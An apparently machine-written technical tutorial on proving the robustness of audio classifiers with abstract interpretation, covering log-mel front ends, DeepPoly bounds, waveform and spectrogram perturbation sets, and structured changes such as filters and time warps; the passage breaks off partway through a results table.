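# Verifying Audio Classifiers with Abstract Interpretation

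## How an audio classifier works and what a robustness certificate states

An audio classifier is a program that takes a recording and returns one label from a fixed list: a spoken command, a speaker's name, or a type of noise such as a dog's bark. Verifying such a classifier means proving mathematically that its label stays the same for every recording in a stated set, usually all slightly altered versions of one recording. Many of the tools for this were first developed for image recognition and use abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis in which a verifier computes with simple shapes that contain all possible values instead of with single values. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to speech in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* with a verifier named PROVER, which they present as the first to certify realistic speech classifiers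 built on recurrent networks.

### From samples to a label

When someone says "stop" into a microphone, the microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. The textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* gives 16,000 measurements a second as a common rate for microphone speech, with each measurement stored as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. A wave needs at least two measurements per cycle to be captured, so this rate captures frequencies only up to 8,000 Hz. One second of "stop" becomes a list of 16,000 numbers, called the waveform.

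Some networks read the waveform directly, but more often a fixed computation called the front end first turns it into features that are easier to classify. These features usually form a log-mel spectrogram, a table of the logarithm of the signal's energy in each short stretch of time and each band of frequencies. The numbers below follow the settings in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, where Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) classify one-second clips from Speech Commands, a public collection of single spoken words.

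Speech changes constantly, so the front end cuts the waveform into frames short enough that the sound is roughly steady within each. A frame here holds 400 samples (25 milliseconds), and a new one starts every 160 samples, so the frames overlap and most samples fall into two or three of them. The clip holds 98 whole frames.

The next step is pre-emphasis, which Ryou and colleagues include but some front ends omit. It subtracts from each sample a fixed fraction of the sample before it, $s_j - \alpha s_{j-1}$, commonly with $\alpha = 0.97$. Slow waves nearly cancel because they hardly change from one sample to the next. With this $\alpha$, a constant signal of 1 shrinks to 0.03, while a signal that alternates between +1 and −1 grows to ±1.97. Voiced speech has more energy at low frequencies, according to the lecture slides *Speech Signal Analysis*, and pre-emphasis evens this out. Windowing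 then multiplies each frame by a bell-shaped curve that fades the samples near both ends, because an abrupt cut would distort the frequency analysis.

That analysis is the Fourier transform. Any complicated wave is a sum of sine waves, and for each frequency the transform computes two sums of the samples in the frame, one weighted by a cosine and the other by a sine. These sums are the real and imaginary parts of a complex number, and the sum of their squares is the power at that frequency. Park and colleagues use a transform of size 1,024, which yields 513 power values per frame, spaced evenly from 0 to 8,000 Hz.

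Human hearing does not space frequencies evenly, and the mel scale approximates its spacing with the formula $m = 1127 \ln(1 + f/700)$. A 100 Hz step covers about 150 mels starting from 0 Hz but only about 24 starting from 4,000 Hz. The front end therefore applies triangular mel filters, which each pool the power around one frequency and are wider and further apart at higher frequencies, as the online *Speech Recognition Course* describes. Sixty-four filters reduce the 513 power values to 64. After the front end takes the logarithm of each, "stop" is a table of 98 by 64 numbers.

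For a verifier it matters which of these steps are linear, meaning that they only multiply by constants and add. Ryou and colleagues regroup the whole front end into four stages with this in mind:

1. A linear stage covers pre-emphasis, windowing and the weighted sums of the Fourier transform. One matrix multiplication does all of it.
2. Every entry is squared.
3. A second linear stage adds the pairs of squares and applies the mel filters, again as one matrix.
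4. Every entry goes through the logarithm.

The table then goes into a neural network. Park and colleagues use a convolutional network, which scans the table much as it would a picture. PROVER's speech classifiers contain an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the table frame by frame and keeps a gated memory of earlier frames. Both kinds of network output one score per label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. Many classifiers then convert the scores into probabilities, but this preserves their order, so a verifier can work with the raw scores.

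### Local robustness

Small, crafted noise can change a speech model's output. Ryou and colleagues cite attacks, built with full access to the model, that succeeded every time against DeepSpeech, a system that transcribes speech rather than classifying it. Research on such attacks continues, for instance in *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), so a model that correctly recognises "stop" may fail to recognise it after a slight change to the waveform.

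The property that rules this out for one recording is local robustness. In the definition of Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, it requires that all samples in the neighbourhood of a given input receive the same label. To write it down, let $s$ be the waveform, $t$ its correct label, and $P(s)$ the perturbation set, that is, the set of altered waveforms over which the label must hold. Let $z_i(s')$ be the score that the front end and network together assign to label $i$ when the input is $s'$. The classifier is locally robust at $s$ if

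$$z_t(s') - z_i(s') > 0 \quad \text{for every } s' \in P(s) \text{ and every label } i \neq t.$$

The simplest perturbation set $P(s)$, which PROVER's experiments use, lets each sample move up or down independently by at most $\varepsilon$. A specification consists of a perturbation set and the property that must hold on it. A certificate is a proof that the specification holds for one given recording. For a classifier with 35 words, a certificate consists of 34 proven inequalities, one for each wrong word.

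A classifier does not meet this definition if it mislabels even one waveform in $P(s)$, however unlikely that waveform is to occur by chance. $P(s)$ includes the original recording, so the classifier also fails on any recording it already gets wrong, and experiments normally leave such recordings out.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that nobody can write a formula that determines which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could would hardly need the network. The same is true for deciding which waveforms are the word "stop". Local robustness avoids this problem by starting from one recording that a person has labelled and requiring only that the classifier assign that label to every waveform in a set around it. It does not cover another speaker's "stop", or the same speaker's on another day, unless those waveforms are in the set.

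### Testing, attacking, proving

One way to test local robustness is to add random noise to the recording a thousand times and check whether the label ever changes. If it never does, that is evidence about only those thousand waveforms. Testing every possible waveform is infeasible, because even if each of the 16,000 samples could take only two values, the number of waveforms would have 4,817 digits.

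An attack is a more directed search that typically follows the gradient of the scores, the direction in which a small change to the waveform lowers the correct label's score most. If the attack succeeds, it produces a waveform that violates the inequality, which disproves robustness. If it fails, robustness remains unproven, because a better attack might have succeeded. Park and colleagues likewise say that noise tests and attacks motivate work on robustness but do not certify that the prediction holds under every perturbation in the neighbourhood.

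For each wrong label $i$, a verifier computes a lower bound on $z_t - z_i$ over all of $P(s)$, without checking individual waveforms. If every bound is positive, the certificate holds. This argument depends on the bounds being sound, and a bound or verifier is sound only if it never excludes a value that can occur.

When the computed number is zero or negative, some waveform in the set may flip the label, or the true minimum may be positive and the verifier's estimate too low. The verifier should then return "unknown". A verifier that may return "unknown" for a property that is true is called incomplete. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, a set of slides on a verifier that runs on graphics processors, calls the two verdicts "robust" and "possibly non-robust". The slides justify accepting incompleteness on the grounds that exact certification of neural networks is NP-hard, which means that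 the running time of every known exact method explodes with network size in the worst case.

Attacks and incomplete verifiers together give upper and lower limits on how many recordings are robust. Suppose, with invented figures, that a verifier certifies 60 of 100 correctly classified recordings and an attack breaks 15 others. The true number of robust recordings then lies between 60 and 85, with 25 recordings undecided. The certified share, which is the percentage of tested, correctly classified inputs for which the verifier found a proof, is therefore a lower limit on the share that are robust. A low certified share may be due to a fragile classifier or an imprecise verifier, and more evidence is needed to determine which.

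Rounding can also make a verifier unsound. Networks run on floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so a proof about exact real numbers may not hold for them. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) name two earlier verifiers with this problem, and they built their own, DeepPoly, to be sound for floating-point arithmetic as well.

### Interval bounds and what they forget

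Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977, long before anyone wanted to verify a neural network. The verifier picks a family of simple shapes and needs, for every operation $f$ in the pipeline, a matching rule $f^{\#}$ that works on shapes. Writing $\gamma(a)$ for the set of values that a shape $a$ contains, the rule is sound if

$$f(\gamma(a)) \subseteq \gamma(f^{\#}(a)).$$

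The new shape must contain every result of applying the real operation to a value in the original shape, though it may also contain values that can never occur. If each rule meets this condition, so does the whole chain from waveform to scores, because each step starts from a shape that already contains every possible value.

The simplest shapes are intervals, which give each quantity its own lower and upper limit. Computing with them takes only basic arithmetic. For example, if $y$ lies in [−2, 2] and $z$ lies in [1, 3], then $y + z$ lies in [−1, 5]. This is fast and sound, but intervals do not capture how quantities depend on each other, as almost all of them do in a network.

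A tiny example, adapted from the one in Singh and colleagues' paper, shows the cost. Take two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and compute

$$y = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z = x_1 - x_2.$$

Both $y$ and $z$ lie in [−2, 2], and those intervals are exact. Interval arithmetic then puts $y + z$ in [−4, 4]. But $y + z$ equals $2x_1$, which lies in [−2, 2]. The sum could reach 4 only if $y$ and $z$ were both 2, which would require $x_2$ to be 1 and −1 at once. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible case because it doesn't track the inputs that $y$ and $z$ share.

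Suppose the correct label's score exceeds the only other label's score by $y + z + 3$. The true minimum of this margin is 1, so the classifier is robust on the whole set. Interval bounds give a lower bound of −4 + 3 = −1, so the verifier returns "unknown".

### DeepPoly and backsubstitution

DeepPoly repairs this by remembering more. It is an abstract domain, the technical name for a family of shapes with its rules, and *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used certifiers based on abstract interpretation. PROVER builds on it too. For each quantity $n$ in the computation DeepPoly stores four items, which *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) writes as $\langle l_n, u_n, L_n, U_n \rangle$. The first two are ordinary numbers, an interval. The other two are linear expressions in quantities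 computed earlier, one that stays below $n$ and one that stays above it:

$$l_n \le n \le u_n, \qquad L_n \le n \le U_n.$$

For a linear operation, both expressions equal the operation itself, so this step loses no precision. In the example, DeepPoly records that $y$ is $x_1 + x_2$ and $z$ is $x_1 - x_2$.

Backsubstitution uses these records to bound $y + z + 3$ from below. The verifier replaces $y$ and $z$ with their expressions and gets $2x_1 + 3$. It inserts the input limits only now that the expression contains nothing but inputs, and the smallest value is −2 + 3 = 1. The margin is therefore positive, and the verifier can issue the certificate. Only the method of computing the bound has changed, since the network, recording and perturbation set are the same as before.

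In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the replacement layer by layer until it reaches the input. For a lower bound, it replaces each quantity that has a positive coefficient with its lower expression and each quantity that has a negative coefficient with its upper expression. For an upper bound, it does the reverse. If each input may move by at most $\varepsilon$ from its original value and the remaining expression is $\sum_j A_j x_j + b$, the minimum is the expression's value at the original input minus $\varepsilon \sum_j |A_j|$. In the example, this again gives 3 − 1 · 2 = 1. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), for example, uses the same procedure outside speech.

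DeepPoly starts to lose precision at nonlinear operations, because it has to bound a curve between two straight lines. One example is ReLU, the operation max(0, $y$) that many networks apply after each linear layer. If $y$ is never negative, or never positive, ReLU is a straight line on that range and the bounds are exact. If $y$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the upper line is the chord $u(y - l)/(u - l)$. For the lower line, DeepPoly uses either 0 or $y$, whichever makes the area between the two lines smaller.

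We can extend the example with $p = \max(0, y)$ and $q = \max(0, z)$ and compute an upper bound on $p + q$. Interval analysis puts both in [0, 2], which gives a bound of 4. DeepPoly uses the chords $p \le 0.5y + 1$ and $q \le 0.5z + 1$. Their sum is $0.5y + 0.5z + 2$, which backsubstitution reduces to $x_1 + 2$, giving a bound of 3. The true maximum is 2, so DeepPoly halves the error of the interval bound. The remaining error comes from bounding each max with a straight line.

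Keeping both lower lines for ReLU would be more precise, but the verifier would have to track every combination of them, so an expression with $p$ positively weighted ReLU outputs would have $2^p$ lower bounds. Singh and colleagues therefore allow only one lower line and one upper line. Bounding a single quantity then takes time proportional to the number of layers and to the square of the widest layer's size. If this is too slow, the verifier can stop the substitution partway and use the intervals stored there, which gives less precise bounds.

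Comparing the scores at the end can lose precision, just as the earlier layers can. In Singh and colleagues' full example, one output lies in [1, 5.5] and the other in [0, 2]. Subtracting these intervals allows a difference as low as −1, so the proof fails. DeepPoly instead treats the difference as a new quantity and substitutes backwards through the layers. A term that occurs in both scores cancels, which shows that the difference lies in [1, 4] and the property holds. This is why the definition of local robustness above uses differences between scores, and why a verifier bounds each difference directly.

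### What sound adds to the problem

A verifier for images can usually start at the network's first layer, because the pixels an attacker changes are the network's inputs. In audio, the attacker changes the waveform, which a front end transforms with operations such as squares and logarithms before it reaches the network. Ryou and colleagues observe that the front end turns a box of waveforms into a non-convex set, which would take too much computation to propagate exactly through a large network. The verifier therefore has to enclose this set in a simpler one before it analyzes the first layer, and the looseness of that approximation carries into every later bound.

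The logarithm amplifies small changes in quiet sounds. Raising the energy in a band from 0.001 to 0.002 changes its logarithm as much as raising it from 1 to 2, so a perturbation that is negligible in the middle of a vowel can greatly shift the features of a near-silent frame. The logarithm also has no finite lower bound if the energy may be zero. If a Fourier sum may lie anywhere in [−0.1, 0.3], its square may be 0. When this is true of every sum feeding a mel filter, the lower limit on the filter's energy is also 0. Linear bounds on the square can be negative, where the logarithm is undefined. The verifier therefore needs bounds designed for this pipeline.

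The dependence between two quantities in the small example occurs throughout the audio features. Each sample enters two or three overlapping frames and affects nearly every frequency in each of them, and all 98 by 64 features are functions of the same 16,000 samples. A verifier that reduces the features to separate intervals before analyzing the network loses these dependencies.

Long inputs are the other difficulty, because a recurrent network carries its memory from frame to frame. A loose bound in the first frame loosens the bounds in every later frame, and the loss of precision accumulates. In tests on images cut into slices, which served as short artificial sequences, Ryou and colleagues found that the number of frames affected precision more than anything else they varied. An LSTM loses more precision at every frame because it multiplies pairs of uncertain quantities, and good linear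 bounds are much harder to find for these products than for ReLU.

Longer sequences also take more time to verify. The verifier has to compute interval limits at every frame, and backsubstitution from each frame has to pass through all the frames before it. If passing through one frame counts as one step, a sequence of seven frames takes 21 steps and one of 98 frames takes 4,753.

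## Small changes to the waveform or to the spectrogram

A certificate covers only the inputs in its perturbation set, so how informative it is depends on that set. The two natural choices for audio are a set around the recording's samples and a set around the features that the front end computes from them. A certificate for one does not generally apply to the other.

### The waveform box and its decibel level

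In symbols, the set that lets each sample move independently by at most $\varepsilon$ is

$$P(s) = \{\, s' : |s'_j - s_j| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every sample } j \,\}.$$

This set is a box with one dimension per sample, so a one-second recording at the usual rate gives a box with 16,000 dimensions. The box contains every waveform made by adding a quiet enough sound to the recording, such as hiss, mains hum, a click or a faint voice saying "go". If the recording peaks near the top of the 16-bit range, the box also contains waveforms that a 16-bit file can't store, but a proof for the whole box still holds for those it can.

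The number $\varepsilon$ means little until one knows how loud the recording is. Ryou and colleagues therefore state it as a relative decibel level, as they already did in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), an earlier version of the PROVER paper. The largest sample determines the level of a signal,

$$\mathrm{dB}(s) = \max_j \, 20 \log_{10} |s_j|,$$

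and the level of a perturbation $\delta = s' - s$ is the difference between the two:

$$\mathrm{dB}_s(\delta) = \mathrm{dB}(\delta) - \mathrm{dB}(s).$$

The measure comes from research on attacks. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses it for an attack on DeepSpeech but omits the absolute value, which is needed because negative samples have no real logarithm.

The largest perturbation in the box has size $\varepsilon$. If $D$ is its relative level and "peak" is the largest $|s_j|$, then $D = 20 \log_{10}(\varepsilon / \text{peak})$, and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

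$$\varepsilon = \text{peak} \times 10^{D/20}.$$

Every 20 dB downwards divides $\varepsilon$ by ten. A recording that peaks at 0.5 has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.00005 at −80 dB.

| Relative level $D$ | $\varepsilon$ as a fraction of the peak | One part in |
|---|---|---|
| −70 dB | 0.000316 | 3,162 |
| −80 dB | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| −90 dB | 0.0000316 | 31,623 |
| −100 dB | 0.00001 | 100,000 |
| −110 dB | 0.00000316 | 316,228 |

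At −100 dB, $\varepsilon$ is smaller than one step of the 16-bit format even for a recording at full volume. Ryou and colleagues also use $\varepsilon$ for the level, so an $\varepsilon$ of −80 dB in their results is a value of $D$ here.

For comparison, the perturbations Carlini and Wagner used to make DeepSpeech output a phrase of their choice averaged −31 dB, or 2.8% of the peak, and 95% of them lay between −15 and −45 dB. The average is about 90 times the largest $\varepsilon$ in the table, so a certificate at −70 dB does not cover a perturbation of that size. These figures do not show that a classifier is safe below −45 dB, because turning "stop" into any other word is much easier than making a transcription system output a whole chosen sentence, and may need a far smaller change.

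### Boxes around the features

A verifier can avoid the front end altogether by placing the box around the features. Let $F(s)$ be the table of features that the front end computes from $s$, with one entry $F(s)_{k,b}$ for each frame $k$ and feature $b$. The feature-space specification requires the label to hold on

$$Q = \{\, v : |v_{k,b} - F(s)_{k,b}| \le r_{k,b} \ \text{ for every } k \text{ and } b \,\}.$$

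Each entry has its own radius $r_{k,b}$, and a radius of zero keeps the entry fixed. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (Pal and Johnson, 2023) distinguishes four variants by which entries may change, and verifies them with star sets, another family of shapes. The last two columns below count the entries that may change for the longest recordings in the paper's vowel data, with 29 time steps of 12 coefficients each, and for the 98-by-64 log-mel spectrogram described earlier.

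| Variant | What may change | Vowel data | Log-mel spectrogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature, single instance (SFSI) | one feature at one time step | 1 | 1 |
| Single feature, all instances (SFAI) | one feature at every time step | 29 | 98 |
| Multifeature, single instance (MFSI) | every feature at one time step | 12 | 64 |
| Multifeature, all instances (MFAI) | every feature at every time step | 348 | 6,272 |

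When the radii are equal, the MFAI box contains the other three, so a certificate for it also holds for them. A certificate for the SFSI box covers only one particular entry, and a change of the same size to the neighbouring entry needs a separate proof.

*Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson, 2023) defines the four variants for networks that estimate a battery's charge and a turbine's remaining life, not for audio. In those networks' inputs, each time step is a separate sensor reading, and a glitch in one reading is a realistic fault. In a log-mel spectrogram with overlapping frames, a click in the middle of the recording affects two or three frames. A box that lets only one frame vary therefore describes a fault in the feature table better than it describes anything a microphone might pick up.

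Pal and Johnson's definition of the radius is also awkward, because it is a percentage of the entry's value and so an entry of zero cannot change. For a logarithmic entry, the energy whose logarithm is zero depends on the units. If a band has energy 1, its natural logarithm is 0 and the entry is fixed. Recording the same sound at ten times the amplitude raises the energy to 100 and the logarithm to 4.6, and a 50% radius then lets the energy rise or fall by a factor of ten. In their experiments, Pal and Johnson departed from this definition and set the radius at 50 to 90% of the mean value.

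### When a feature certificate covers the waveform

Suppose a verifier has certified the feature box $Q$. The proof carries over to the waveform box if the front end sends every waveform in $P(s)$ into $Q$:

$$F(P(s)) \subseteq Q.$$

The certificate does not cover any waveform in $P(s)$ whose features lie outside $Q$, although the classifier may still label such a waveform correctly.

A toy front end shows how easily this happens. It cuts four samples into two frames of two and takes the natural logarithm of each frame's energy, the sum of its squared samples. Let the recording be (0.5, 0.5, 0.01, 0.01), a loud vowel followed by a near-silent pause, and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.005, which is −40 dB. The vowel's feature can move by about 0.02 in either direction. In the pause, both samples can drop from 0.01 to 0.005, which cuts the energy to a quarter and lowers the feature by 1.39.

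A certificate for a feature box with radius 0.1 everywhere does not transfer, because the pause's feature can leave the box, even though the radius is more than the vowel needs. The certificate would transfer if $\varepsilon$ were lowered to −80 dB, since the pause's feature would then move by only about 0.01. Alternatively, one can keep $\varepsilon$ and certify a box with unequal radii, say 0.03 for the vowel and 1.4 for the pause. If the samples in the pause are no larger than $\varepsilon$, their energy can reach zero, and no finite radius works unless the front end sets a minimum energy.

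PROVER starts from the waveform box and constructs a region that encloses all the features the box can produce. A method that starts from a feature box needs a separate proof that this box contains all of those features.

The feature box can also contain far more than the waveform box does. Reversing the sign of every sample leaves all the powers, and therefore all the log-mel features, unchanged. Any feature certificate for $s$ also covers $-s$, which differs from $s$ by up to twice its peak, or +6 dB. The waveform boxes in the decibel table are all far too small to contain $-s$. Writing about randomized smoothing, a statistical way to certify a classifier, Park and colleagues point out that log-mel features are nonlinear and cannot be inverted, so a region around the features does not define a comparable region around the waveform. Their 2026 experiments compare the two spaces. The same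 reasoning applies to boxes.

### Spectrograms that no recording produces

Some points in a feature box correspond to no sound at all. Take three samples $a$, $b$ and $c$, with one frame holding $a$ and $b$ and the next holding $b$ and $c$. The Fourier transform of two samples is just their sum and their difference, so the spectrogram consists of four numbers:

$$a+b, \quad a-b, \quad b+c, \quad b-c.$$

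For the recording (1, 1, 1) these are 2, 0, 2 and 0. If the first number rises to 2.1, as a feature box may allow, and the others stay the same, the first frame implies that $b$ is 1.05, while the second implies that it is 1. No waveform fits both frames, and none would fit after a much smaller change either. *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms* (2018) describes the general condition that consecutive frames must imply the same waveform where they overlap.

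Signal-processing researchers call a spectrogram consistent if some waveform produces it. *Audio Inpainting in Time-Frequency Domain with Phase-Aware Prior* (2026) notes that the transform typically yields more coefficients than the signal has samples. In Park and colleagues' front end, each of the 98 frames yields 1,024 real numbers before squaring, so 16,000 samples determine 100,352 numbers. Consistent spectrograms then fill only a subspace with at most as many dimensions as there are samples, as *Consistent ICA* (2020) explains, so a point picked at random from a box around one of them is almost certainly inconsistent. Marafioti, Holighaus and Majdak (2021), in *Time-Frequency Phase Retrieval for Audio*, use the same term for magnitudes alone. The same argument applies there, since 98 frames of 513 magnitudes make 50,274 numbers, still more than the 16,000 samples.

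The dimension-counting argument stops working once the mel filters have reduced the spectrogram to 6,272 entries, fewer than the number of samples in the waveform. PROVER's front end is even coarser, with ten mel features for each 256-sample frame and a new frame every 200 samples. Counting dimensions therefore cannot show that a box of such spectrograms contains any that no waveform could produce.

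Even when there are fewer features than samples, overlap between frames can make some combinations of feature values impossible. For example, suppose a waveform has five samples and three frames of three samples, each starting one sample after the last, and the only feature is the logarithm of the frame's energy. Every sample in the middle frame also belongs to the first or the last, so the middle frame's energy cannot exceed that of the other two combined. If all five samples are 1, each frame has energy 3. A feature box with radius 1 around these values includes a case that no waveform can produce, in which the middle frame's energy rises to 8.15 while the outer ones fall to 1.10 each.

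This constraint excludes nothing in the box when the radius is below about 0.35. It also depends on heavy overlap between frames. In Park and colleagues' front end, an interior frame shares every sample with its neighbours, although windowing weakens the constraint by fading the shared samples. In PROVER's front end, 144 of the 256 samples in a frame belong to no other frame, so one frame can be loud by itself. How much of a log-mel box is impossible therefore depends on the box's width and the front end's settings.

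A feature certificate is still valid if it covers impossible spectrograms, but it is harder to obtain, because the verifier has to prove the label for inputs that no waveform can produce and may fail on one of them. When Marafioti and colleagues' inverse transform turns an inconsistent spectrogram into sound, that sound has a different spectrogram. An attack on features that finds a spectrogram that flips the label has therefore found a counterexample in feature space, but somebody still has to find a waveform that flips the label.

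### Where the decibel level misleads

Even for a waveform box, a single number based on peak amplitude describes the perturbation only crudely. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that this measure of distortion may not be perfect, but they expect a small enough perturbation to be inaudible.

The measure ignores duration. A click that changes one sample by $\varepsilon$ and a hiss that changes all 16,000 by $\varepsilon$ have the same level, but the hiss has 16,000 times the energy, a difference of 42 dB. The recording's peak is also an unreliable reference, because a single loud sound can raise it. If a door slams during a quiet sentence and its peak is ten times that of the speech, the same relative level allows ten times the change to every word. A different paper with the same main title, *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021), defines its decibels as a ratio of intensities, so its figures are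 not comparable with PROVER's.

The peak also doesn't show how large the perturbation is relative to the quiet parts. In the toy recording above, $\varepsilon$ was 1% of the vowel's amplitude (−40 dB) but half of the pause's (−6 dB). An alternative is the segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which averages the ratio over short segments. *Dompteur* (2021) uses it as a proxy for perceived quality. For the toy recording it is 23 dB, compared with 37 dB for the ratio over the whole recording, because the pause counts as much as the vowel.

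A loud sound also hides quieter ones near it in frequency, an effect called masking. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) reports listening tests on attacks shaped to stay under the masking threshold. Listeners who compared a shaped attack with an unshaped one judged the shaped one less distorted 91% of the time. They still told the shaped attack apart from the clean recording 71% of the time, compared with 95% for the unshaped attack.

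Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, asked 200 volunteers to rate how similar altered music clips sounded to the originals. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the ratings. That figure probably overstates the problem for the waveform box, because the test pooled six kinds of change, including shifts in pitch and speed, which alter nearly every sample but leave the music easy to recognise. The test also did not include the peak-based level, so it does not show how well that level predicts whether small added noise is audible.

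The relative level of a perturbation also depends on the recording's volume. Doubling every sample while keeping $\varepsilon$ fixed lowers this level by 6 dB, although the box stays the same size. Park and colleagues derive the same shift for certificates that limit the perturbation's total energy. *WaveGuard* (2021) describes an attack limit of 500 on the 16-bit scale as fairly perceptible. That limit is −36 dB relative to a recording at full volume but −20 dB relative to one that peaks at 5,000. *WaveGuard* reports the relative level alongside the limit for each attack.

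If the perturbation's level is instead fixed relative to the recording's, $\varepsilon$ grows with the recording's loudness, but a certificate for the quiet version still does not cover the loud one. Multiplying the waveform by $c$ adds $2 \ln c$ to every log-mel feature, so the network receives a different input and the verifier has to be run again. Scaling each recording to a standard loudness first removes this dependence. The scaling is then part of the classifier, and the verifier has to bound it too, because changing one sample alters the factor applied to all of them.

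## Volume, filters, noise and other structured changes

Doubling a speaker's distance from the microphone roughly halves the amplitude of the direct sound, scaling every sample by the same factor. A waveform box around the original recording contains the quieter one only if $\varepsilon$ is at least half the original's peak, or −6 dB relative to that peak. A box that wide also contains the original with a different word added at half the original's peak level, so no useful classifier could assign the same label to everything in the box. With $\varepsilon$ at −80 dB, the box covers volume changes of at most 0.01%, which is less than a thousandth of a decibel.

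Rooms and microphones cause the same difficulty because they alter all samples by a common rule, whereas the box lets each sample change independently. Researchers usually only draw examples of background noise and reverberation, as Park and colleagues note. A verifier can instead use a set defined by a few parameters, each with its own range.

### Which changes are linear

Let $\varphi(s, \theta)$ be the waveform that results from applying a change with parameters $\theta$ to the recording $s$, and let $\Theta$ be the allowed range of the parameters. The perturbation set is then

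$$P(s) = \{\, \varphi(s, \theta) : \theta \in \Theta \,\}.$$

*Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (2026) defines audio transformations in this general form, but its method bounds the probability of an error rather than proving that none occurs.

Such a set is easiest to verify when $\varphi$ is linear in its parameters:

$$\varphi(s, \theta) = b + \theta_1 d_1 + \dots + \theta_m d_m.$$

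Here $b$ and the $d_i$ are fixed waveforms that the verifier precomputes from the recording. The front end's first stage multiplies the perturbed waveform by a matrix $M$, which gives $Mb + \theta_1 M d_1 + \dots + \theta_m M d_m$. This is still linear in $\theta$, so DeepPoly loses no precision until the front end squares the Fourier sums. The verifier adds the formula as an extra layer in front of the classifier and treats $\theta$ as the input. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) introduced such layers for image classifiers. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* uses one for a radio signal of unknown strength, which has the same formula as a change in volume.

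The table applies this test to common changes in sound. The derivations here, and those for log-mel features further down, are our own.

| Change | New sample $j$ | Parameters | Linear in the parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain (volume) | $g\,s_j$ | $g$ | yes |
| Recorded noise $n$ | $s_j + a\,n_j$ | $a$ | yes |
| Filter or room | $\sum_k h_k s_{j-k}$ | $h_0, h_1, \dots$ | yes |
| One echo after $d$ samples | $s_j + a\,s_{j-d}$ | $a$, with $d$ fixed | yes |
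| Time shift | $s$ read at position $j - \tau$ | $\tau$ | no, needs interpolation |
| Speed and pitch | $s$ read at position $rj$ | $r$ | no, needs interpolation |

Suppose $n$ is a recording of a fan, scaled to the same peak as the speech. If $a$ ranges from 0 to 0.1, the set includes the fan at up to −20 dB, which is a thousand times the amplitude that a waveform box at −80 dB allows. The certificate would cover only this fan recording. With three recorded noises, each with its own parameter, it would cover all their mixtures within the parameters' ranges.

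The numbers $h_k$ in the third row are the impulse response, the sound that comes out when a single click goes in. They are applied to the recording by convolution, which is linear in the impulse response because the recording is known. A room that rings for half a second has 8,000 coefficients at the usual sampling rate, so letting them all vary freely no longer gives a small set. One can instead mix a few measured impulse responses with uncertain weights, but the mixtures don't always correspond to plausible rooms. For example, an equal mix of an echo at 10 milliseconds and one at 20 gives two weaker echoes at those times, not one at 15.

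Whether a change is linear also depends on which quantity is uncertain. With a single echo, the output is linear in the echo's strength $a$ but not in its delay. If the echo repeats, each repeat is multiplied by $a$ again, so the formula contains $a^2$, $a^3$ and so on, and is no longer linear in $a$.

### Shifts in time and pitch

A shift by a whole number of samples needs no abstraction at all. At 16,000 samples a second, shifts of up to 10 milliseconds either way give 321 waveforms, and one can run the classifier on each. Real delays fall between samples, however, and the usual simple remedy is to interpolate between neighbours:

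$$s'_j = (1-\tau)\,s_j + \tau\,s_{j-1}, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1.$$

This interpolation is linear in $\tau$, so a verifier can represent it exactly, but it only approximates a delay. For a delay of half a sample, it reduces a 4,000 Hz tone to 71% of its amplitude and removes an 8,000 Hz tone. More accurate interpolation uses weights that are not linear in $\tau$.

Playing a recording faster raises its pitch, and the reading position moves further from the original with every sample. In a one-second clip at 16 kHz, a 1% increase in speed shifts the reading position of the last sample by 160 samples. As the increase grows from 0 to 1%, that position passes through 160 pairs of neighbouring samples, each with its own interpolation formula. Raising the pitch without shortening the clip takes further processing. Randomized smoothing, the statistical method, can avoid the need for linear bounds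 on such changes.

Interpolation also makes it harder to reason backwards from an altered recording to the original. Shifting a recording by half a sample and then back does not restore it, because each sample becomes half its old value plus a quarter of each neighbour. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, describe the same problem for rotated images. Proving that a rotated image keeps its label under further small rotations does not prove that the original image has that label. A gain change can be undone exactly if the recording doesn't clip, since halving the volume undoes doubling it.

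### Proofs for filters and time warps

Duong, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, verified keyword classifiers against several of these changes. The classifiers read waveforms of 4,000 samples directly, without a spectrogram, and Duong and colleagues trained them on Speech Commands. For a low-pass filter, a high-pass filter or an echo with a fixed impulse response $p$, their perturbation set is the straight line from the original to the filtered recording:

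$$s' = s + z\,(p * s - s).$$

The star stands for convolution, and the only parameter, $z$, sets the filter's strength, from no effect at $z = 0$ to full effect at $z = 1$. A second set warps the time axis by a fixed pattern of offsets scaled by $z$, using linear interpolation. The results below are for the speech classifiers, with 360 problems in each row.

| Change | Range of $z$ | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
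|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or echo | 0 to 0.1 | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter or echo | 0 to 0.5 | 349 | 1 | 10 |
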